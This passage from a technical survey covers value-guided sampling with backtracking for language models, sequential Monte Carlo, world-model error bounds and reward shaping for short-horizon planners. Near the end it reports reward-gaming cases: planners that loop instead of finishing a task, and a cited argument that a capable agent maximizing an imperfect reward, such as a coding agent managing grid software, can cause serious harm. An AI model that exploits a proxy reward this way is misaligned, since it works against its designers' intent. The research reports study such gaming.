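In another example, the base model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward is the fraction of 1s, as in the additive task. With β = 1/H, the target picks 1 with probability 0.73 at every step. Suppose the value estimate for each partial text is the exact value of that text without its last token. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2.

A late estimate is the same whether the new token is 0 or 1, so it can't guide the choice between them. Action-level sampling therefore picks each with probability 0.5, as the base model does. The estimates contain the right information only after the token is chosen, so a sampler would have to go back to use it.

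### Estimates that agree with each other

These failures don't occur if each estimate equals the average of the estimates one token later, because the leftover factors are then all 1. Rohatgi and colleagues call such estimates consistent. Consistent estimates are the exact value function of some other outcome score, so action-level sampling draws exactly from the target for that score. If the estimates are also all within 10% of the true values, no text's probability is off by more than a factor of 1.21, however long the text is.

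A network that learns values by regression has no particular reason to be consistent. One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model q and define the values through its probabilities:

V̂(sa) = V̂(s) × q(a|s) / p(a|s)

This may explain why earlier experiments found that values defined through a model guide token choices better than separately trained value networks do, although values defined this way may be harder to learn.

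### Deleting a token

The solution that Rohatgi and colleagues propose for inconsistent estimates is VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats the partial texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete texts at the leaves, and takes a random walk on it. From a partial text s, the walk can delete the last token or add a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

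- delete the last token: V̂(s)
- add token a: p(a|s) × V̂(sa)

At each step, the walk also has a 50% chance of staying where it is, which the proof requires. Without deletion, the walk would be action-level sampling.

With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), so the walk deletes as often as it adds. Errors change this balance. In the example with the late signal, if the last token was 0, the next estimates are lower than the current one, so the walk deletes that token in about 65% of its moves. The figure is about 41% if the last token was 1, so the late information now affects which tokens the walk keeps.

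To see why the walk reaches the right target, we can give the edge between s and its parent the weight p(s) × V̂(s). Multiplying the weights in the list by p(s) shows that the walk chooses among the edges at s in proportion to these weights. In the long run, such a walk crosses each edge equally often in both directions and spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its edges. A complete text y has only one edge, which has weight p(y) × τ(y) if the algorithm uses the true outcome score for complete texts. Complete texts then appear in exactly the target proportions.

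Errors in the value estimates for partial texts affect how long the walk spends on unfinished texts and how quickly it converges, but not the relative frequencies of complete texts after it converges. In this respect, the estimates act like the potential in reward shaping.

The method adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989. Their walk uses approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample those solutions nearly uniformly. The method uses approximate values in place of the counts.

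### What the walk costs

If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the walk needs about H² × (1 + ε)^4 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimates that are off by a factor of 2 multiply the number of steps by 16. The H² factor is expected, since a walk that moves up and down about equally often needs roughly H² moves to travel H levels.

The walk may also stop at an unfinished text. The total edge weight is about the same at every level of the tree, so only a fraction of order 1/H of the time goes to complete texts. Rerunning until the walk ends on one brings the total to about H³. Making the walk pause longer at complete texts would reduce this to H², which may be the limit for algorithms of this type. For the three-letter example with 100 letters and ε = 0.1, the methods compare as follows, again ignoring constants:

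| Method | What it uses | Growth in cost | Cost at H = 100 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level sampling | Outcome score | (3/2)^H | 4 × 10^17 | As small as desired |
| Action-level sampling | Value estimates | H | 100 | 0.19 |
| VGB | Both | H³ | 1,000,000 | As small as desired |

### Which errors are tolerable

It is hard to guarantee a bound on every estimate from a trained network, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result. It requires the ratios V̂/V and V/V̂ to average at most 1 + ε over partial texts from the target distribution, and it doesn't need the true outcome score. The number of steps rises to about H^5, and the result guarantees only that most of the target's texts are not sampled far too rarely. With H = 20, ε = 0.1 and an exception for 10% of the target, a text outside that 10% could still be about 12,000 times too rare. This loss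 is polynomial, whereas action-level sampling can make typical texts exponentially too rare.

More familiar measures of accuracy are not enough. Suppose exactly one text of 40 binary tokens is correct, and the estimates are 0 for the first 20 tokens and exact afterwards. No estimate is off by more than a millionth, because the true values of short partial texts are tiny. But the estimates don't help the sampler until it has guessed 21 tokens correctly, and the chance of that is about one in two million.

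Measuring relative error on the base model's own texts doesn't work either, because correct texts may need an opening that the base model rarely writes (the coverage problem described earlier). So a low training loss doesn't mean the value estimates are accurate enough for VGB.

### Brackets and test cases

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete text it reached. This saves time but gives up the guarantee that the output follows the target, so the experiments test a variant of the algorithm in the theorems.

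The main test used strings of 32 correctly nested brackets. The researchers trained a small language model on data in which 80% of the brackets were square, then gave it an opening half made entirely of round brackets. They trained value networks on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 samples with each method, without access to the true score:

| Method | Average steps per text | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
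|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Action-level sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Choosing the best candidate at each token gave the highest accuracy but lost most of the variety, while VGB kept both accuracy and variety. However, anyone who can check the finished string could repeat action-level sampling until it succeeds, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB is therefore most useful when no final check is available or when the distribution of answers matters.

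A second test measured the distribution directly, using the true score at the last step and 12 different openings. VGB matched the correct positions of opening brackets better than action-level sampling on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. It took about 416 steps per text. Outcome-level sampling, which is exact, took 604, so avoiding all error takes only about 45% more steps for texts this short. The version of VGB with momentum was no better than action-level sampling on this measure.

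In the Python experiment, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. Every method used the true score at the end, so the comparison covered only valid test cases. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.75 for VGB and 92.20 for action-level sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The methods used similar types of object and produced similar shares of distinct test cases.

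The benefit also depended on the value network's input. VGB was more accurate when the network received an average of the model's internal states over all the generated tokens, but not when it received only the latest token's state.

In another experiment, the model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and the only guide was a check that no "e" had appeared so far. The standard method excludes any token that would immediately break the rule, which can leave the model with no natural way to continue. One of its sentences contained the word "hamburgars". VGB used the same check with a constant discount for each remaining token, and a language-model judge rated its sentences more coherent. Here too, a correct step label is a poor value estimate.

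### Many drafts in parallel

VGB has to take its steps one after another, which makes it slow on modern hardware. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them by a token, then copies some and drops others according to how their estimated values have changed. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the distance from the target is at most

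√( H² × C_act × (1 + D) / N )

where C_act is the largest ratio between the target's and the base model's probabilities for a single token, and D measures the average error of the value estimates. The running time grows only as H if all the texts run in parallel, compared with at least H² for VGB. But the bound asks for many texts. In the three-letter example with 100 letters, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 1.5 million.

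In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) prove that Sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time if the Bellman error at each step is of order 1/H, where H is the number of steps. Sampling without such accurate guidance can take exponential time. The threshold makes sense because H factors of 1 + 1/H multiply to less than 2.72, so the total error stays bounded as texts get longer. They also prove that guiding a single text without correction can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the values are perfect.

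Two other papers extend backtracking to different kinds of generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in tokens in any order, so the walk can also start from a finished draft and repair it. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous outputs, and this version also keeps the correct target when the intermediate scores are wrong.

The theory is less successful at predicting performance on maths problems. Golowich and colleagues found that Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 partial solutions beat choosing the best of 32 complete ones on most problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. But more accurate value estimates did not lead to more correct answers, and often went with fewer. They leave the reason as an open question.

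Guidance can also make answers worse than no guidance. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which the base model correctly answered a question about dictionary guide words by majority vote. The verifier gave higher scores to reasoning that confused alphabetical order with similarity of meaning, and sampling with those scores shifted the answers towards the wrong one. Backtracking would not fix this if the same verifier also scored the finished answers, because the walk would then converge to the verifier's target.

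## Errors in a learned model of the environment

When a language model adds a token to a text, the next state is the old text plus the token, but when a robot pushes a block, the block's next position is harder to predict. Many agents in settings like the robot's learn a model of the environment, also called a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent plans by feeding each predicted state back into the model, which produces an imagined trajectory called a rollout. It can then take the action whose rollouts have the highest total predicted reward, or train a policy on the rollouts as if they were real. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can build up over the steps, as Bellman residuals do in a critic.

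### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on this build-up is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation. Now run the real process and the model side by side from the same starting state, under the same policy. Two distributions at distance ε share 1 − ε of their probability. While both processes are in the same state, we can therefore couple their chance events so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. By step t the model has made t − 1 predictions, so the chance that the two have parted is at most

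1 − (1 − ε)^(t−1) ≤ (t − 1)ε

This also bounds the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the state at step t. If the reward at that step lies between 0 and some maximum, the error in its predicted expected value is at most that maximum times this distance.

Older proofs use the simpler expression on the right. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the one on the left and show that no smaller bound holds in general. For a task with H = 50 and ε = 0.01, adding up the errors over all steps gives:

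| Reward | Simple bound | Its value | Share of the largest return | Share under the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 at the last step | (H − 1)ε | 0.49 | 49% | 39% |
| Up to 1/H at every step | (H − 1)ε/2 | 0.245 | 24.5% | 21% |
| Up to 1 at every step | H(H − 1)ε/2 | 12.25 | 24.5% | 21% |

When the total reward is equal, step rewards have half the error of the outcome reward, because a reward at step t depends on only t − 1 predictions. That is 24.5 predictions on average, compared with 49 for a reward at the last step. The step rewards in the last row have 25 times the error of the outcome reward in the first row only because their total is 50 times larger.

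Lobel and Parr's worst case resembles a machine that never breaks, modeled as having a 1% chance of breaking at each step. If the only reward is 1 for still working at step 50, the model predicts a value of 0.61. If each working step earns 1/50 instead, it predicts 0.79. The true value is 1 in both cases.

Delaying rewards does not by itself cause the larger error. If a designer gives the rewards in the second row as a sum at the end, and the agent's rollouts keep the running total, the model's estimate for any policy has exactly the same error. The bound for last-step rewards is higher because it also covers rewards that depend only on the final state, such as one for whether the machine still works. Potential-based shaping also leaves the error unchanged, as long as the agent computes the shaping terms from its predicted states.

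An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the error in the table, as with estimated advantages. The lemma assumes that the bound ε holds for every state and action. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) needs only the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. But engineers measure the error on their data, so the coverage problem described earlier remains.

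### When errors shrink, grow or cancel

Total variation is a strict measure for physical tasks. If a model always predicts a block's position 1 mm away from where it lands, the true and predicted states never match exactly, so ε = 1 and the lemma is useless, even though the model may be accurate enough for the task.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) measures the error as a distance instead. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to ε, and the learned dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After k predictions the error is at most

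ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

If L is below 1, the dynamics contract and the error levels off. If L = 1 it grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if L is above 1 it can grow exponentially. When the error in the reward is proportional to the error in the state, L also determines how much the timing of the reward matters. For 50 steps, in multiples of ε:

| L | Largest error in the last state | Average over all 50 states | Ratio |
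|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 49 | 24.5 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1,057 | 223 | 4.7 |

When a learned model predicts the path of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, its early errors fade, so an outcome reward is only slightly harder to predict than step rewards. In a game of billiards, a tiny error in the first collision changes all the later ones, so the outcome reward is much harder to predict.

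Both kinds of growth appear in *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in simple physical settings. One model, MoSim, was accurate over short horizons, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of three other models changed less with the horizon. Errors fell in later steps on a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest.

These bounds are also loose when errors partly cancel, as random Bellman residuals do. With L = 1 and independent errors of about 1 mm, the typical error after 49 predictions is 7 mm, while the bound is 49 mm.

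### Models that predict only what matters for value

Because the simulation lemma can't be tightened in general, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model. One option is to ignore errors that don't affect value. A driving model that predicts every cloud incorrectly has a large error ε, but it may still rank routes correctly.

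Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if both models give the same average of

r + γ v(s′)

in every state, for every policy and function in those sets. This is the Bellman update, the calculation that a value-based planner performs. If the sets contain everything the planner will use, it can replace the true model with an equivalent one and reach the same result.

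Requiring a model to preserve only the updates of chosen functions under chosen policies can be much less demanding than requiring it to predict every transition. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full model has about 40,000 transition probabilities. Preserving the updates of ten functions under every policy imposes one equation per function, state and action, or 4,000 in all. As the sets of functions and policies grow, fewer models meet the requirement, until only the true model does.

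Engineers usually train a model by maximum likelihood, which means making the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the model has limited capacity, this method can miss an available value-equivalent model because it uses capacity on details the planner doesn't need. In their tests on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tight. Some tests trained the model using the true values of random policies, which an agent wouldn't normally have, but the advantage remained when training used functions the agent could represent. Grimm and colleagues also suggest that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

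The reward determines the functions for which the model has to give correct updates. If a designer shapes the reward by V∗, the optimal values are all 0, and the update for v = 0 is just the expected reward. Any transition model is then good enough, but the difficulty moves to the reward model, which has to predict a shaped reward that depends on the next state.

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to robots whose policies learn inside a video model. It trained the video model so that a policy would earn more reward in the target simulator after learning from imagined rollouts. A policy trained in this model had an average success rate of 72.5% over five simulators, against 59.4% for one trained in an ordinary video model, although the *DRILL* model's error in predicting pixels was 17% higher. Training the *DRILL* model also took some extra practice in the target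 simulator, but that practice alone can't explain the gain, because a policy trained with the same amount of practice and no video model averaged only 25.5%.

*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that predict web pages or text games. It evaluates such a model by whether an agent makes the same decision from the model's predictions as it would in the real environment, because a prediction can closely resemble the real text and still lead to a different action.

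### Why a poor model calls for a short horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that when a model is learned from limited data, planning less far ahead than the task lasts can produce a better policy. They compare planning too far ahead to overfitting, because a longer horizon increases the number of policies that could look best depending on small errors in the estimated transitions.

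Let γ_eval be the discount factor that defines the task, and γ the smaller one the planner uses. With known rewards of up to 1 and n samples of every state and action, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²) × √( log(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it shrinks as γ rises. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

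Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, using γ_eval = 0.99. They estimated models from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 steps each, planned with different values of γ, and measured the loss of the resulting policies in the true environment. The loss was U-shaped in γ, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. On average, the best γ stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead in a task with an effective horizon of 100. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each plan on a model built from held-out data, came close to the best fixed choice at every data size.

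They found the same pattern with tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling trajectories from an accurate simulator. An intermediate search depth was always best, and that depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The formula is too loose to use for choosing γ. At γ = 0.6, its first term is 97.5, although no policy can lose more than 100. Actual losses were far smaller, partly because the random environments gave rewards at every step, so a short-sighted plan still collected a good deal of reward.

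Rewarding only the final outcome removes this safeguard. A planner that looks 3 steps ahead and adds no estimate of later value assigns every action the same value until the last 3 steps. A planner with γ = 0.6 does count a reward 50 steps away, but gives it a weight of only about 10^(−11). It also chooses a 5-step shortcut that works 10% of the time over a 10-step route that always works.

The protection against overfitting also weakens. If every state has a unique action with the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0. But if only one of the 10 states gives any reward, both actions tie in the other nine at γ = 0, so at least 512 of the 1,024 policies remain candidates. Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that raising γ never removes any of them. A shorter horizon still lowers the factor 1/(1 − γ)², but it hardly reduces the number of policies that could look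 best.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an influential method that separates the length of the rollouts from the length of the task. MBPO starts each rollout from a state in the real data and follows the model for only k steps. It trains the policy and a critic on many of these short rollouts, and the critic estimates the value of everything after step k.

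"When to Trust Your Model" first derives a bound that implies the best rollout length, k, is 0, meaning that the agent should not use the model at all. This bound pessimistically assumes that the model is much less accurate for new policies. In the paper's measurements, models trained on more data coped better with a change of policy, and a bound that uses the measured error can favor short rollouts.

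On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were fairly accurate but gave worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

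Hopper gives a reward at every step. With an outcome reward, the critic would have to supply the whole value of most fragments.

More recent work has made long rollouts useful in offline learning, where the agent can't correct its critic with new experience. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the usual penalties on actions missing from the data. Short rollouts then failed because the critic greatly overestimated values. A longer rollout reduces the critic's influence. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout has a weight of 0.99 after 1 step, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512.

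Their method routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. It trains several models and stops a rollout when the models' predictions disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, it did about as well as leading methods that keep the penalties and set new records on 7. The best rollout length therefore depends on whether the model or the critic is less reliable.

### Error growth in recent world models

In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a world model for autonomous driving had an average reward error of 0.86 at the first imagined step and 3.70 at the fifth. The error grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in the simple form of the lemma. It was partly systematic, because the model predicted too many large penalties, such as those for collisions. Moderate rollout lengths gave the best policies.

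Systematic errors can be hard to notice because each rollout looks plausible. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, varied the friction under a simulated walking robot controlled by DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent. Reducing friction from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the robot's real reward from about 650 to 200, but their measure of motion in imagined rollouts barely changed. The model saw only five observations before each rollout, which may have been too few to reveal the friction. In a separate comparison, a policy trained on 64-step rollouts received a reward of about 400, compared with 955 for one trained on the standard 15-step rollouts. Schäfer and colleagues don't claim that the friction problem caused this gap.

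The objective used to train a model affects how long its rollouts remain useful. When Kang and colleagues lengthened imagined rollouts from 20 to 200 steps on one set of robot tasks, the success rate of the policy trained in the ordinary video model fell from 67.4% to 49.8%. With their own objective, the success rate peaked at 83.4% with 100 steps and was still 78.6% with 200.

A model's one-step error can be a poor guide to how well it plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task with distant goals, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner. The comparison covered only three versions, which also differed in how much history they used, so it does not establish a general rule.

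World models built from language models have similar problems. In *From Word to World* (2025), action sequences generated inside such a model mostly still worked in the real environment for three structured text games, with consistency ratios of 91% to 96%. In more open-ended environments the predictions drifted, and adding real observations substantially reduced the error. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a false fact into a model's description of the state. The falsehood persisted in a model that took its own predictions as input, but its effect faded in a model that reasoned directly from the starting state to the later one.

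Many robot controllers limit the effect of model errors by making a new plan from a real observation after every action, so their predictions need to be accurate only over the length of each plan. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one such controller on four simulated tasks and found that plans of 6 to 14 steps worked best. Extending plans from the usual 6 steps to 20 lowered the reward on three of the tasks by 9% to 86%.

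## Rewards for a planner that cannot look far ahead

Replanning every few steps limits the effect of model errors, but it creates a problem when the reward is far away. Even with a perfect model, a planner that searches 3 steps ahead can't rank its plans if the only reward comes at step 10. A designer can help by adding step rewards or an estimate of how good the state is where each plan ends. If the step rewards come from potential-based shaping, the two solutions are the same.

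### Shaping puts a value at the end of the search

A simple planner tries every sequence of d actions in its model, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, and then plans again. Researchers call the state at the end of each sequence a leaf. Since the 1950s, designers of chess programs have added an estimated value L for the leaf, which makes the total

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1) r_{d−1} + γ^d L(s_d)

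Suppose the designer instead adds the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. The intermediate potentials cancel, and the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1) r_{d−1} + γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

All the plans start from s₀, so the last term doesn't affect the choice. If Φ = L, both planners choose the same action. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved this equivalence in both directions in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011). Over a complete task, the final potential is 0, so shaping can't change which policy is best. A short search stops earlier, so the leaf's potential stays in the total and can change which plan has the highest total.

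Suppose an agent is in a corridor, 10 steps from a door. Going through the door earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns anything, and γ = 0.9. The agent can move forward or back, and it searches 3 steps ahead.

| Three-step plan | Steps left to the door | Reward within the search | True value of the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three forward | 7 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Two forward, one back | 9 | 0 | 0.430 |
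| One forward, two back | 11 | 0 | 0.349 |
| Three back | 13 | 0 | 0.282 |

The plans tie unless the planner uses leaf values, which put the best plan 0.101 ahead of the second. Errors in the estimates can't change the choice if each is smaller than half this gap, or about 0.05. When plans also collect rewards during the search, the designer has to compare the plans' totals, including those rewards, and errors in the leaf values are multiplied by γ^d.

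This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A potential equal to minus the number of steps to the door is off by more than 7 at every leaf in the table, but it ranks the leaves correctly.

A slightly deeper search doesn't make up for poor estimates in a long task. With a perfect model, searching d steps ahead lowers Singh and Yee's bound on the total loss from 2γε/(1 − γ) to 2γ^d ε/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, searching three steps instead of one lowers the bound by only 2%.

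Adding the same constant to every estimate is harmless unless some plans end the task during the search, because terminal states must keep a potential of 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, study this in small grid worlds where stepping into lava ends the episode. They use a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, the best step towards the goal gets a shaping reward of about 0.12, while a step into lava gets about 0.5. The total shaping for a complete episode is the same either way, so dying is never optimal, but a one-step planner would walk into the lava. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a penalty of 0.5.

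The agent was a PPO learner that saw only a small area around itself. Although it did not plan by search, it too depended heavily on nearby rewards. With a potential based on straight-line distance, it died more than twice as often early in training as it did without shaping, and it learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning in the lava task. In a task with walls and no lava, however, some runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, and shifting the potential didn't fix this.

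### Rewards designed for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping covers only a few of the rewards a designer could try. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) search a chosen family of reward functions for the one that makes the agent do best on the designer's own objective.

In their first task, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and finding it can take 8 steps of lookahead. With a reward of 1 per worm and a shallow search, the bird often has no worm within range and moves at random. The designed reward adds a bonus for actions that the bird hasn't taken recently in its current state, which makes it search the corridors systematically.

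Sorg and colleagues tuned this reward separately for search depths from 0 to 9. At depth 0 it made no difference, because the bird ignores all rewards. From depth 8 on, the true reward alone gave optimal behavior. At the depths in between, the designed reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of search.

Three other experiments removed the limit on search depth but gave the agent a poor description of its surroundings. The results, in worms per step, were:

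| Agent's limitation | Random actions | True reward | Designed reward | Agent without the limitation, or best route around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm from a distance | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Can't tell two dark cells apart | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Model leaves out how the wind depends on the worm | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.083 |

In the first of these, planning for the true reward did far worse than acting at random. The agent's model couldn't keep track of the worm, so planning further ahead didn't help. In the other two, the designed reward penalized places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, so the agent learned to walk around them. A reward tuned for one of the two also worked well in the other.

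Sorg and colleagues (2011) directly compared designed rewards with leaf values in a 5-by-5 maze with eight pits that sent the agent back to the start. If the planner examines every possible outcome to depth d, using V∗ at the leaves corrects perfectly for the short search, and no designed reward can do better. But real planners usually sample only some outcomes, so errors arise throughout the search, and taking the maximum over noisy estimates makes actions look too good. Unlike a leaf value, a general reward can depend on what happened on the way to the leaf.

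The first sampling planner tried two random outcomes for each action, in a maze where moves failed 20% of the time. General rewards beat leaf values at every depth and led to nearly optimal behavior. With V∗ at the leaves, searching one step ahead worked better than searching three, because the deeper search added more sampling error than it removed. The second planner, UCT, builds its search tree from sampled trajectories, and the early ones contain many bad actions. It did better with tuned leaf values at depth 5 than at depth 15, while general rewards again worked well at every depth.

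This comparison favors general rewards because their table had a separate entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf values had only one entry per state. With the larger table, a designer can assign a reward of 1 to the right action in each cell. The planner then needs no search, because the rewards already encode the solution. The results show that such rewards can correct a planner's errors, but finding them took tens of thousands of tuning steps on each small maze.

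### What more search does to a designed reward

A designed reward that isn't based on a potential may work for a planner only at its current strength. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives a reward of 0.3 for every move forward and no penalty for moving back. A planner that searches two steps ahead walks to the door and goes through.

A planner that searches three steps ahead also walks up to the door. One step away, it compares two plans:

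- Going through earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.30.
- Stepping back, returning and then going through earns 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 1.3 = 1.32.

The planner therefore steps back. From there, the best plan is to go straight through the door, so it steps forward again and faces the same choice. It never goes through, and neither does any planner that searches further. The reward stops helping with just one extra step of search, even though the model and all the calculations are exact.

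As in the bicycle example, potential-based shaping would remove the gain from this loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus like the one in the corridor, which rewarded getting closer to the goal without penalizing moving away. None of the 20 agents they trained with it learned the task. By their calculation, an agent could earn about 2 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two cells, which is comparable to the reward for reaching the goal.

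A similar weakness appears in the last experiment that Sorg and colleagues reported in 2010. A two-link robot arm had to swing its tip above a line at a height of 0.5 as quickly as possible, and the best designed reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at every step. An agent that could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn more by never finishing. The learner in the experiment didn't find this strategy, and the reward helped it at every setting except the coarsest representation of the state.

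Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of a designed reward shrinks as the agent's limits disappear. This applies when the designer chooses the reward again for each agent, and so can return to the true reward when it works best. If the designer keeps the old reward while the agent improves, performance can fall below its earlier level, as it does in the corridor.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent tends to produce worse outcomes than random or simple behavior when it maximizes a fixed reward that only approximates what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can avoid this and still give valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid. Random code changes would probably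 never be accepted, so causing serious harm requires skill.

Their result doesn't favor outcome rewards over step rewards. In their model, an "outcome" can be a whole sequence of observations, so the reward can be a single final score or a sum of scores along the way. An outcome reward avoids the loop in the corridor only because it matches what the designer wants. If the final score is a poor approximation, more search can make the problem worse too.

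### Shaping with a smaller discount

A learning agent can also use a value estimate to shorten its effective horizon. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called HuRL. The designer supplies a guess h(s) at the optimal value of each state and chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ h(s′)

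new discount = λγ

In effect, the task stops after each step with probability 1 − λ, and h(s′) then replaces all later rewards. The agent still acts in the original task, but it learns as if it were looking ahead a random number of steps, 1/(1 − λ) on average, with h as the leaf value. At λ = 0 it considers only the immediate reward and h, and at λ = 1 it ignores h and solves the original task.

HuRL is closely related to shaping. With a discount of λγ, its reward differs from the ordinary shaped reward r + γh(s′) − h(s) only by a potential-based term. The estimator of Schulman and colleagues used the same shaped reward and discount, with the learner's own critic as h.

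With λ < 1, fewer future rewards matter and the task is easier to learn. The cost is bias, because the best policy for the new task may not be the best for the old one. If h is within ε of V∗, apart from a constant, Cheng and colleagues prove that this bias is at most ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε. Applying the same assumption directly to their definition of bias gives a tighter bound of 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ). At λ = 0, this is the bound of Singh and Yee for a greedy agent. For γ = 0.99:

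| λ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − λγ) | Published bound on the bias | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 10,000ε | 198ε |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2,550ε | 99ε |
| 0.95 | 17 steps | 35ε | 9.9ε |
| 1 | 100 steps | ε | 0 |

Setting h too low matters only in states that the best policy would visit, but setting it too high anywhere the learned policy can go may attract the agent to a bad state. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic guesses, such as the value of a policy that someone has already tried. Designers of classical search algorithms usually want the opposite, an estimate that never undervalues a state.

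Pessimism is not enough on its own. In a chain of ten states, the best policy had to accept a small loss early on to earn more later. Cheng and colleagues tried the value functions of two poor policies as h. One policy acted at random, and the other short-sightedly avoided the loss. The short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state, but the random policy's values were the better guide because they rose and fell in the same places as V∗. HuRL found the best policy with the random policy's values, even at λ = 0.5, but not with the short-sighted policy's values.

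They also tested HuRL on simulated robots. In a reaching task where every step gave a reward of -1 until the arm reached its target, h was based mainly on the distance to the target. HuRL learned this task much faster than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method, while SAC with ordinary shaping did poorly. On four tasks with frequent rewards, they fitted h to returns from earlier policies. HuRL again usually learned faster, though the gain on one task was minor and on another it may have converged to a worse policy.

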